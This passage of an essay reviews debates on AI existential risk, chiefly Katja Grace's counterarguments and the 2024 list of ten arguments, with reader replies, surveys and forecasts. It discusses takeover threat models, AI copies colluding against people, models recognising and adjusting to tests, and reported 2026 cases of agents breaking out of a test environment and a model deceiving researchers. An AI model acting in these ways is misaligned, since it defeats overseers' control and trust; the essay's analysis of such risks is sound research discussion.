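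Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. Jenner and Treutlein reply that the case for danger depends on AI getting better at taking over than people are at defending themselves, not on headroom in most tasks. They think this is clearly possible, and though they offer no detailed argument, their reasoning is sound. Grace's example of forks doesn't affect it, and she lists competitive tasks among those with plenty of headroom, because a side can gain by being slightly better than its opponent even when there is no more to be won overall. Her lawyers stay evenly matched only if both sides have equally good AI and both AIs do what their clients want.

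### How much AI, and how soon?

Grace writes that taking over the universe would help her find romance, but it is so difficult and would take so many resources that she never considers it. An AI trying to maximize Amazon's market share might likewise sell people absurd amounts of stuff without finding that murder was its best strategy. She accepts that a takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, and asks how much easier. As with the five-year plans discussed earlier, the answer depends on the chance of success.

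Byrnes partly answers this by arguing that as more groups build advanced AI, it becomes more likely that one system will aim to control everything. The others would then have to stop it. He sees a problem with relying on them, because systems not inclined to make ambitious long-term plans may also be bad at anticipating a rival that makes them.

The amount of AI labour also affects whether AI could take control. If all AI systems together are slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably can't take over the world, but if they match a million human civilizations, they probably can. Grace imagines a long early period when AI does a tiny fraction of the world's thinking and spends most of it on assigned tasks, leaving too little for scheming.

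AI systems could put a lot of thinking into gaining power even if it were a tiny fraction of the world's total. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's cognitive work, agents do half of that, and the agents spend 1% of their effort on gaining power. That is 0.005% of the total, or roughly the thinking of 400,000 people, four times as many as worked on the Manhattan Project. The agents might work together in secret, or the effort might be scattered among thousands of systems with different goals, in which case it might achieve nothing.

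The early period might also be short. If AI labour starts at 1% of human labour and doubles every year, it catches up in less than seven years. If it doubles every five years, it takes about 33 years, which is closer to the "several decades" in Grace's scenario.

People who expect faster change often point to a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Grace replies that technology already helps improve technology, and that a loop can run at any speed. To illustrate, suppose the first major advance takes a year, and each later one takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

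| Time for each advance, compared with the last | First 10 advances | Unlimited advances |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10% less | 6.5 years | 10 years |
| The same | 10 years | Never finished |
| 10% more | 16 years | Never finished |

AI could be helping with the research in every row, but in the last row the problems get harder faster than the help improves. Only the first row resembles the sudden explosion in the more dramatic stories, and even there the process takes two years. No real process could continue without limit, but the model shows why evidence of a feedback loop isn't enough to predict a sudden takeover. One would also need to know how the time between advances is changing.

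Grace adds that rapid destruction of the world seems unlikely at first sight, because nothing has ever done it. Byrnes thinks this record is weak evidence about how difficult it would be. He believes that small groups of people are already able to cause several deadly pandemics at once, so the absence of such attacks suggests that almost nobody capable is trying.

### Does "not yet" mean "never"?

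Jenner and Treutlein mainly reply that Grace considers the wrong level of capability. She asks whether an AI somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower humanity, but they expect people to keep building stronger systems for ever harder objectives, such as preventing all diseases, until one is able to take over. Byrnes similarly argues that if groups of humans are powerful because they cooperate and use tools, groups of AIs will sooner or later do both, and that a society of trillions of AIs is a worrying prospect.

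This reply counters any argument that depends on AI being only slightly superhuman. Grace concedes as much in some of her scenarios, where she writes that AI systems without money or rights might still take power in the long run if nothing else changes.

But a commenter pointed out that other things do change. An AI that could conquer the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with better defences, including other AI systems. The commenter compared AI to soldiers. In the 16th century, 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and a much smaller modern force could probably have defeated it. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, weapons should eventually become so good that a single soldier can conquer the world. This hasn't happened because everyone else's weapons improved too. Even a coup requires many soldiers to act together, and soldiers breaking their oaths have little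 reason to trust one another.

One of the two conceded that their reply hadn't dealt with this well. He still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it, and he thought nobody yet knew how to make AI systems supervise one another reliably enough. He also thought people might gradually lose control even if no AI ever broke the law. The commenter doubted that AI would jump in ability within six months, but worried that society might fail to adapt even with years of warning.

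The commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether AI systems would collude. The person who replied agreed that they probably would at some point, but wasn't sure this was the most important issue. Copies of one model have a lot in common, which should make it easier for them to cooperate against people and harder for people to use one copy to guard against another. The soldier analogy is weakest here, because soldiers aren't copies of one another.

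OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a small example of defences improving after a failure, but people can learn this way only while failures are small enough to survive.

A delay could also be worth more than Byrnes's "sooner or later" suggests. If the risk of a takeover were 1% a year forever, the total risk would reach 63% after a century and keep rising toward certainty. If the yearly risk started at 1% but halved every decade as people learned to manage AI, the total would never exceed about 18%. Another commenter argued more generally that humanity needn't reach a perfectly safe state if the risk falls quickly enough, and Jenner and Treutlein's side accepted that their post was weak on this. The claim that people will keep building stronger AI therefore doesn't show that catastrophe is likely unless one also argues that safety will improve too slowly.

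### Why haven't corporations taken over?

In part D, Grace rewrites the basic case with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals because it is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society would want, and one that pursues only revenue might serve people well until it was strong enough to harm them. Corporations also have more resources than individuals. The same reasoning therefore implies that corporations will take control of the future from humanity, yet few people expect that. A few lines about machine learning don't apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think they are essential. If corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to take control, then the argument about AI has to include that reason and show that AI is different.

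Jenner and Treutlein write that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than all of humanity, because it contains relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and spend much of their effort coordinating. Nate Soares likewise answers that humans can't be combined into a superintelligent corporation, and that if they could, he would want someone to give it good values too. He therefore accepts that the argument for AI risk would also apply to any corporation that really resembled a superintelligence.

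In a published conversation with Ronny Fernandez about the post, forecaster Ege Erdil argued that coordination is the crucial difference between AI systems and companies. Two AI systems with different goals could build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of both, whereas two companies that merge still have to manage thousands of employees with plans of their own. Fernandez doubted it would be so easy. If the AI systems are huge neural networks that don't understand how they work, he argued, they can't prove that they will keep a bargain, and they would have the same trouble as human developers in giving a successor the right goals. Erdil answered that they would at least know what process had produced them and could repeat it.

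These answers show that AI could be more dangerous than a corporation, but only by adding assumptions to the basic case. Grace's substitution is a successful criticism of the argument she wrote down, in which having goals, having bad ones and being more capable than a person seem to be enough. The repaired argument also requires AI to grow far beyond any human group and to coordinate better than one. Part C gives reasons to doubt that AI would grow that far quickly, but Grace guesses there that AI would coordinate better than people do.

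Another commenter accepted the comparison but argued that someone who warned 500 years ago that corporations would lead to the destruction of life on Earth now looks right, because corporations are building advanced AI faster than anyone else. The reply is clever, but it can't persuade a sceptic because it assumes that AI is an existential danger, which is the point in dispute.

AI Impacts included the comparison with corporations again in its 2024 list, as a counterargument that calls for an explanation. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, replied that no explanation was needed because some corporations obviously could threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check. The reader declined to give a probability when asked, but described a world in which a few giant companies run most production and no government can punish them for taking risks. Someone then asked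 whether the methods that keep corporations in check would also work on AI.

The reader answered that the restraints on corporations might work less well with advanced AI. Multinational companies already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in the tax rules, and a company with advanced AI could apply vastly more intelligence to the search. This supports Grace's view that corporations are safe partly because other people restrain them, and gives a specific reason those restraints could fail against AI. But governments and auditors could also use AI to close the gaps, so the outcome again depends on which side improves faster.

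### How readers received the 2022 post

Readers who disagreed with Grace often praised her post. A LessWrong moderator disagreed with most of its arguments, or at least thought they left out major considerations, but found them very valuable to work through and selected the post for the site's curated list. A later reviewer called it one of the clearest and most comprehensive collections of counterarguments, and singled out the summary of the basic case and the part on goal-directedness.

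The forum's members also vote each year on the best posts of an earlier year. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks Grace's post eighteenth among the 168 that reached the final vote, out of 5,330 published in 2022. First place went to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, so the voters were not generally hostile to pessimism.

Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on these subjects, suggested that someone could reach that view by taking each world she described where a gap in the argument for AI risk matters, and asking whether it would be permanently safe. They might end up with a long list of obstacles to lasting safety, each a way to fail. His own estimate of the risk was 80%.

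The exercise exposes a weakness in several of the descriptions. People would have to keep defending a world where AI systems are dangerous but nobody gives them money or votes. But people can still have time to make a world safer even if it is unsafe in the long run, so finding an obstacle in every scenario is not enough to reach 80% without also thinking that people will fail to overcome the obstacles.

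In his conversation with Erdil, Fernandez liked Grace's post even though he put the chance of catastrophe at 60 or 70%, perhaps higher, if anyone builds AI with general human-level abilities. Erdil was less worried than Grace but thought the post was poor. He said he would be pretty worried if her arguments were all he had. He complained that she often wrote that a claim might not be true without giving a probability, so he couldn't tell whether she meant 10% or 90%.

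That complaint matters because there are sixteen counterarguments. If each had an independent 5% chance of being enough to keep humanity safe, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was enough. At 1% each, the chance would be 15%. The counterarguments overlap, so the true figures would be lower.

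## The 2024 list of ten arguments and how readers judged it

In August 2024, two years after her long post, Grace published a much shorter piece with Nathan Young, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. It gives two to four one-sentence premises for each argument, a few counterarguments and usually the names of people who have discussed the argument favourably. Readers could vote on whether they found each argument compelling.

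| Argument | What goes wrong | Does it need AI with bad goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI agents gain power and pursue goals that are bad for people | Yes |
| Second species | AI dominates humans as humans dominate other animals | Mostly |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | No |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to steer | No |
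| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would hate | No |
| Catastrophic tools | AI helps people invent and obtain other dangerous technologies | No |
| Powerful black boxes | AI that nobody understands does something unintended on a huge scale | Not necessarily |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | No |
| Large impacts | A change this big brings big risks of some kind | No |
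| Expert opinion | Unspecified, but experts take the risk seriously | Depends on the experts' reasons |

The first two arguments are the basic case and the comparison with other animals, both discussed earlier. The other eight matter most to someone who expects developers to give AI good goals, because most of them would still apply if that happened.

The blog post is a snapshot of a wiki page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which names Josh Hart as a third author. The two versions differ in small ways that matter. On the wiki, the people named "probably endorse" an argument, while on the blog they have only "favorably discussed" it. The weaker wording is safer. Young puts 80% on a named person having endorsed the argument at the time of the quote, and the blog post has twenty such attributions, so about four of them should be wrong. (One of the twenty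 is to Grace, who presumably knows.)

### Losing control without a hostile AI

In the argument from inferiority, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people let it make most of them. Humans then no longer control the future, and a future they don't control will probably be bad for them. Grace and Young compare humans in this situation to Henry VI, who became king of England as a child. A child king has official power but struggles to use it in his own interests because his advisers are much more competent.

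In a June 2024 draft of the wiki page, AI Impacts included another premise, that AI would also manipulate situations to take decisions nobody had given it. Without that premise, the argument doesn't depend on AI scheming, but it does assume that people lose control whenever they give away decisions. Often they keep it. For example, someone who follows a navigation app lets it choose every turn but still picks the destination.

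Grace and Young's best counterargument is that people can track which AI systems deserve trust and make them compete for users, as they already do with companies. This works when bad decisions show up quickly and users can tell what caused them, so it works less well for something like a thirty-year investment plan.

People may also be unable to take back decisions they have handed to AI. One reader described a chief executive who overrules an AI adviser and is wrong. Shareholders care about results, so they trust the AI more each time this happens, and competition makes the process hard to escape. This is a better argument than the one on the list because it explains why the loss of control might be permanent. It still doesn't show that the result would be catastrophic, and the reader conceded that it didn't seem "too catastrophic" in its basic form.

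The reader was commenting on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's reply to the list. The researcher, who is mildly worried about AI, doubts that humans control the future even now, since humanity is a mess of conflicting incentives with nobody in charge. That's a fair objection to the word "control", but people can still vote out governments and stop buying products, and would miss those powers if they lost them.

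The argument from speed is that AI will bring change so rapid that people may not have time to make choices that are better than random. Grace and Young give the example of Tetris, in which the blocks fall faster and faster until the player loses. Their counterargument is that AI could also speed up human participation.

The argument depends on whether technology speeds up more than the institutions that respond to it. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law can respond five times to a technology that takes ten years to spread. If the technology spreads in one year, the first law arrives a year late. To respond five times in that year, the legislature would have to pass each law in about ten weeks. AI could draft and analyse bills that fast, but elections and public debate are harder to speed up. The argument gives a good reason to expect more mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't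 necessarily be permanent, and Grace and Young simply assume that a future without continuing human involvement is likely to be bad.

### Conflicting values, dangerous tools and competition

The argument from human non-alignment applies even if AI does exactly what its owners want. People who agree about policy today might want very different things if they had unlimited power. A utilitarian might fill the world with machines that efficiently produce pleasure, a deep ecologist might return it to nature, and a Christian might build magnificent churches. Each could see the others' futures as a terrible loss.

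Grace and Young object that this argument applies to anything that empowers humans, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. This is true of the argument as written, but the danger also depends on how much power people gain and how many people gain it. Electricity made almost everyone more powerful, while an obedient AI workforce owned by one group would mainly empower that group.

The argument also weakens Grace's own case for optimism. In 2022 she suggested that a future run by an AI with values inside the human range would be no worse than one run by other people. That is not very reassuring if some people's ideal future would be a catastrophe for everyone else.

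A LessWrong commenter was more hopeful because many people don't want to impose their ideals everywhere and could unite against anyone who did. Someone replied that the side that wants to win always beats the side that wants to be left alone. A sarcastic follow-up described the nuclear age as if one nation had conquered every rival that could threaten it. No nation has done so, which is some evidence that people who want to be left alone can defend themselves, at least while several of them have nuclear weapons.

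The catastrophic tools argument, the most straightforward of the eight, is that some technologies would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will make such technologies arrive sooner and reach more people. Grace and Young reply that developing a weapon doesn't make its use highly likely, and that weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

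The first reply is weaker than it looks, because of the premise about access. Even if each group that has a weapon is very unlikely to use it, use by at least one group can be quite likely when many groups have one. If each group has a 0.1% chance of using its weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1% a year with ten groups and about 39% with 500.

The second reply is better. The argument requires a weapon that could kill everyone or at least permanently ruin humanity's future, and a weapon can be terrible without doing either. One commenter dismissed the reply because AI can already predict protein structures and clearly has applications in biological weapons, but this doesn't show that AI could produce a weapon that destructive. The argument also requires defences to lag behind. AI could speed up work on vaccines as well as viruses, and the premises don't show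 which would advance faster.

The argument about multi-agent dynamics has the least detail. It repeats the concern from the hub page that AI will intensify destructive competition. The example is nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, when high stakes pushed well-meaning people into risky strategies. Grace and Young draw no conclusion from this, and reply only that AI's effect on the world's many competitions is unclear.

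A commenter gave a much stronger reply: information technology makes it easier to cooperate. An AI that can spot trucks in satellite images can help detect violations of a nuclear treaty. Countries might even allow AI inspectors into their weapons laboratories if everyone could verify that the inspectors would report violations and keep everything else secret. This would solve a problem with human inspectors, who can leak what they see. But countries would have to agree to the inspections first, and intense competition makes that harder.

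### What follows from ignorance, or from size?

Developers produce modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it behaves as they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms it ends up with. According to the argument from powerful black boxes, systems like this are more likely to do something undesired, and a powerful one could do it on a catastrophic scale.

Grace and Young answer that people have long used and improved biological products without fully understanding them, and that extra danger doesn't necessarily threaten all of humanity. *Ten counter-arguments* adds that an engineer can get work out of an engine without knowing what each atom of gas is doing.

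The engine is a poor comparison because gas behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while some AI models can recognise a test and adjust to it, as described earlier. Medicine, which Grace and Young use as a comparison, is closer. Doctors often don't know exactly how a drug works, so they try it on a few volunteers before giving it to millions. Such trials make ignorance tolerable as long as the early failures are small and visible. The argument is a good reason to test AI carefully, but it supports concern about existential risk only if tests can't catch the worst failures.

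The argument from large impacts is weaker still. The argument is that AI will have very large effects, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Grace and Young reply that the world's electricity supply also has enormous effects, yet nobody considers power companies an existential threat. Large effects could also reduce other risks, for instance by helping to prevent pandemics. The argument might persuade someone to look harder for specific dangers, but it seems to add little once they have found some.

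Grace and Young repeat the hub page's warning that the arguments are not independent. Conflicting values, catastrophic tools and destructive competition are at least partly separate routes to disaster. Black boxes and large impacts are mostly reasons to take such routes more seriously, so treating them as further routes would count the same danger twice.

### Do the experts know?

The June draft deliberately left out evidence from opinion, but two months later the list included expert opinion as its tenth argument. Its premises are that AI researchers, forecasters and some other groups are best placed to judge the risk, and that the median members of these groups often give a substantial probability to human extinction or something similar. AI Impacts gives 5% as an example on the wiki and 0.4% to 5% on the blog. That is a big difference for an argument that consists mainly of a number.

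Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause it. On a third question, about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, the median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

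So the answers aren't precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%, but they do show that thousands of people who work on AI don't consider the danger absurd. In a more recent survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risks when asked what worried them most about AI. These results are compatible because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and worry more about a harm that seems nearly certain.

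Grace and Young counter that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none they know of has shown it for speculative events more than five years away. The newest evidence, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), supports them. It compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

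Todd admits that his own forecasts for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, were also too cautious. Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%.

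All of this concerns AI progress, and nobody can check forecasts of extinction in the same way. Still, the 0.4% at the bottom of the blog's range matches the median superforecaster's estimate in a 2022 tournament, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the other experts did. That is a reason to trust the low figure somewhat less, though someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

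### The polls

The argument from expert opinion was in last place in the LessWrong poll when one commenter looked, which surprised the commenter, who thought it was obviously good. Several people explained why they disliked it. One said that AI experts had mostly dismissed human-level AI in the past, and that slightly rewording a question in AI Impacts' surveys moved their predicted dates by 20 years. Another said that machine learning researchers know how to build systems, which is different from knowing how the technology will change the world.

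The most useful answer was that expert opinion isn't what makes AI dangerous, and that the experts based their view on other arguments. Someone who has already weighed those arguments will therefore learn less from the experts' opinion. They can still learn something from it because, as the surprised commenter pointed out, the experts might not have agreed that AI is quite risky, but they did.

Grace and Young also tested the arguments on the American public and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). They surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. As a control, some people read an argument that AI might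 contribute substantially to making music.

Expert opinion also ranked last by how it changed people's estimates. A commenter explained this by pointing out that people's estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, while the argument told them that experts say about 5%. Lowering one's estimate is a sensible response to that evidence, so the low ranking doesn't mean the argument failed to persuade.

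The arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed, while those about bad new agents ranked lower. Too few people read each argument to show that the public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI itself. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If the 500 people were spread evenly over the eleven arguments, about 45 read each one, of whom about nine would raise their estimates and seven would lower them. Chance could easily shift that gap by four people.

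Surprisingly, people rated the control third most compelling, though it was third from the bottom at raising estimates. One commenter suggested that they may have found it compelling as an argument that AI will contribute to music. People evidently understood "compelling" in different ways, which is also a problem for the polls on the list.

Some readers of the list had already complained about this. One wanted to say how far each argument alone would move the probability of catastrophe, from 0.01% up to 90%. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog couldn't tell whether the arguments were meant to show that existential risk is possible or that it is likely, and had often voted no, assuming they were meant to show it is likely. An argument that doubles the odds of catastrophe would move one reader from 1% to about 2% and another from 50% to about 67%. Both might call it compelling, but only the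 second would then think catastrophe is likely.

Another LessWrong commenter called the counterarguments consistently bad, as though Grace and Young hadn't been talking to good critics. But the counterarguments seem to have persuaded some members of the public. In the first survey round, where people saw them below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk and seven raised them. Estimates went up overall in the rounds without counterarguments.

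Some of the commenter's replacements have held up poorly. One was that AI is "guileless" because it has no access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers anyway, according to the reports described earlier. The commenter's observation that language models have a sophisticated understanding of human motives has held up much better, though models may understand those motives without sharing them.

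Someone else was worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained why. When asked what was missing, they mentioned AI that improves itself, AI persuasive enough to take over institutions, recent progress that few people had predicted, and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power and resources. The list's short premises leave these out, but most of them explain how AI would gain power and would fit under the argument from competent agents. They may be a better reason to lengthen the summaries than to add an eleventh argument.

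### An AI researcher's reply

*Ten counter-arguments* agrees with much of the list. Its main claim is that the danger is real but far enough away that people should continue working on both capabilities and safety. It accepts the argument from competent agents in principle, and fully accepts the one from human non-alignment. Its most frequent objection is that AI multiplies whatever people already do, good or bad, so that many of the arguments are really arguments against technological progress.

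This objection works against the argument from large impacts and partly against the one from catastrophic tools. It is weaker against the argument from agents, because earlier technologies didn't pursue goals. It also assumes that good and bad uses grow together, but a single irreversible disaster could outweigh many benefits.

Readers mostly criticised the researcher's view on timing, which was that AI was unlikely to become able to control the future "in the foreseeable future, with the current paradigms". One reader asked whether that meant three years or a thousand, and pointed out that few people had heard of large language models in 2018. Another compared the "for now" in the title to going out for drinks on 5 March 2020, shortly before the pandemic made that a bad idea. The reply was that people could have said the same about computer science in the 1950s, and that pausing it then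 would have been a mistake. That is a good argument against stopping at the first sign of exponential growth, but it gives no way to tell when to stop.

Two years later, the claim that AI is nowhere near dangerous levels of ability is much harder to defend. The researcher's example of a harmless system was a chatbot that can't take actions, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers. Progress has also been faster than almost any group in Todd's comparison expected. This undermines the post's argument that there was plenty of time to continue as before, though it doesn't prove that AI could take control of the future.

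The researcher also proposed that AI systems need to be only as aligned as they are powerful, a standard that doesn't depend on timing. By this standard, a weak system is safe even if its goals are terrible, but a small flaw may make a very powerful system unsafe. OpenAI's agents failed to meet the standard at Hugging Face. The company's later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits the researcher's expectation that developers will favour systems that seem aligned because they are more useful.
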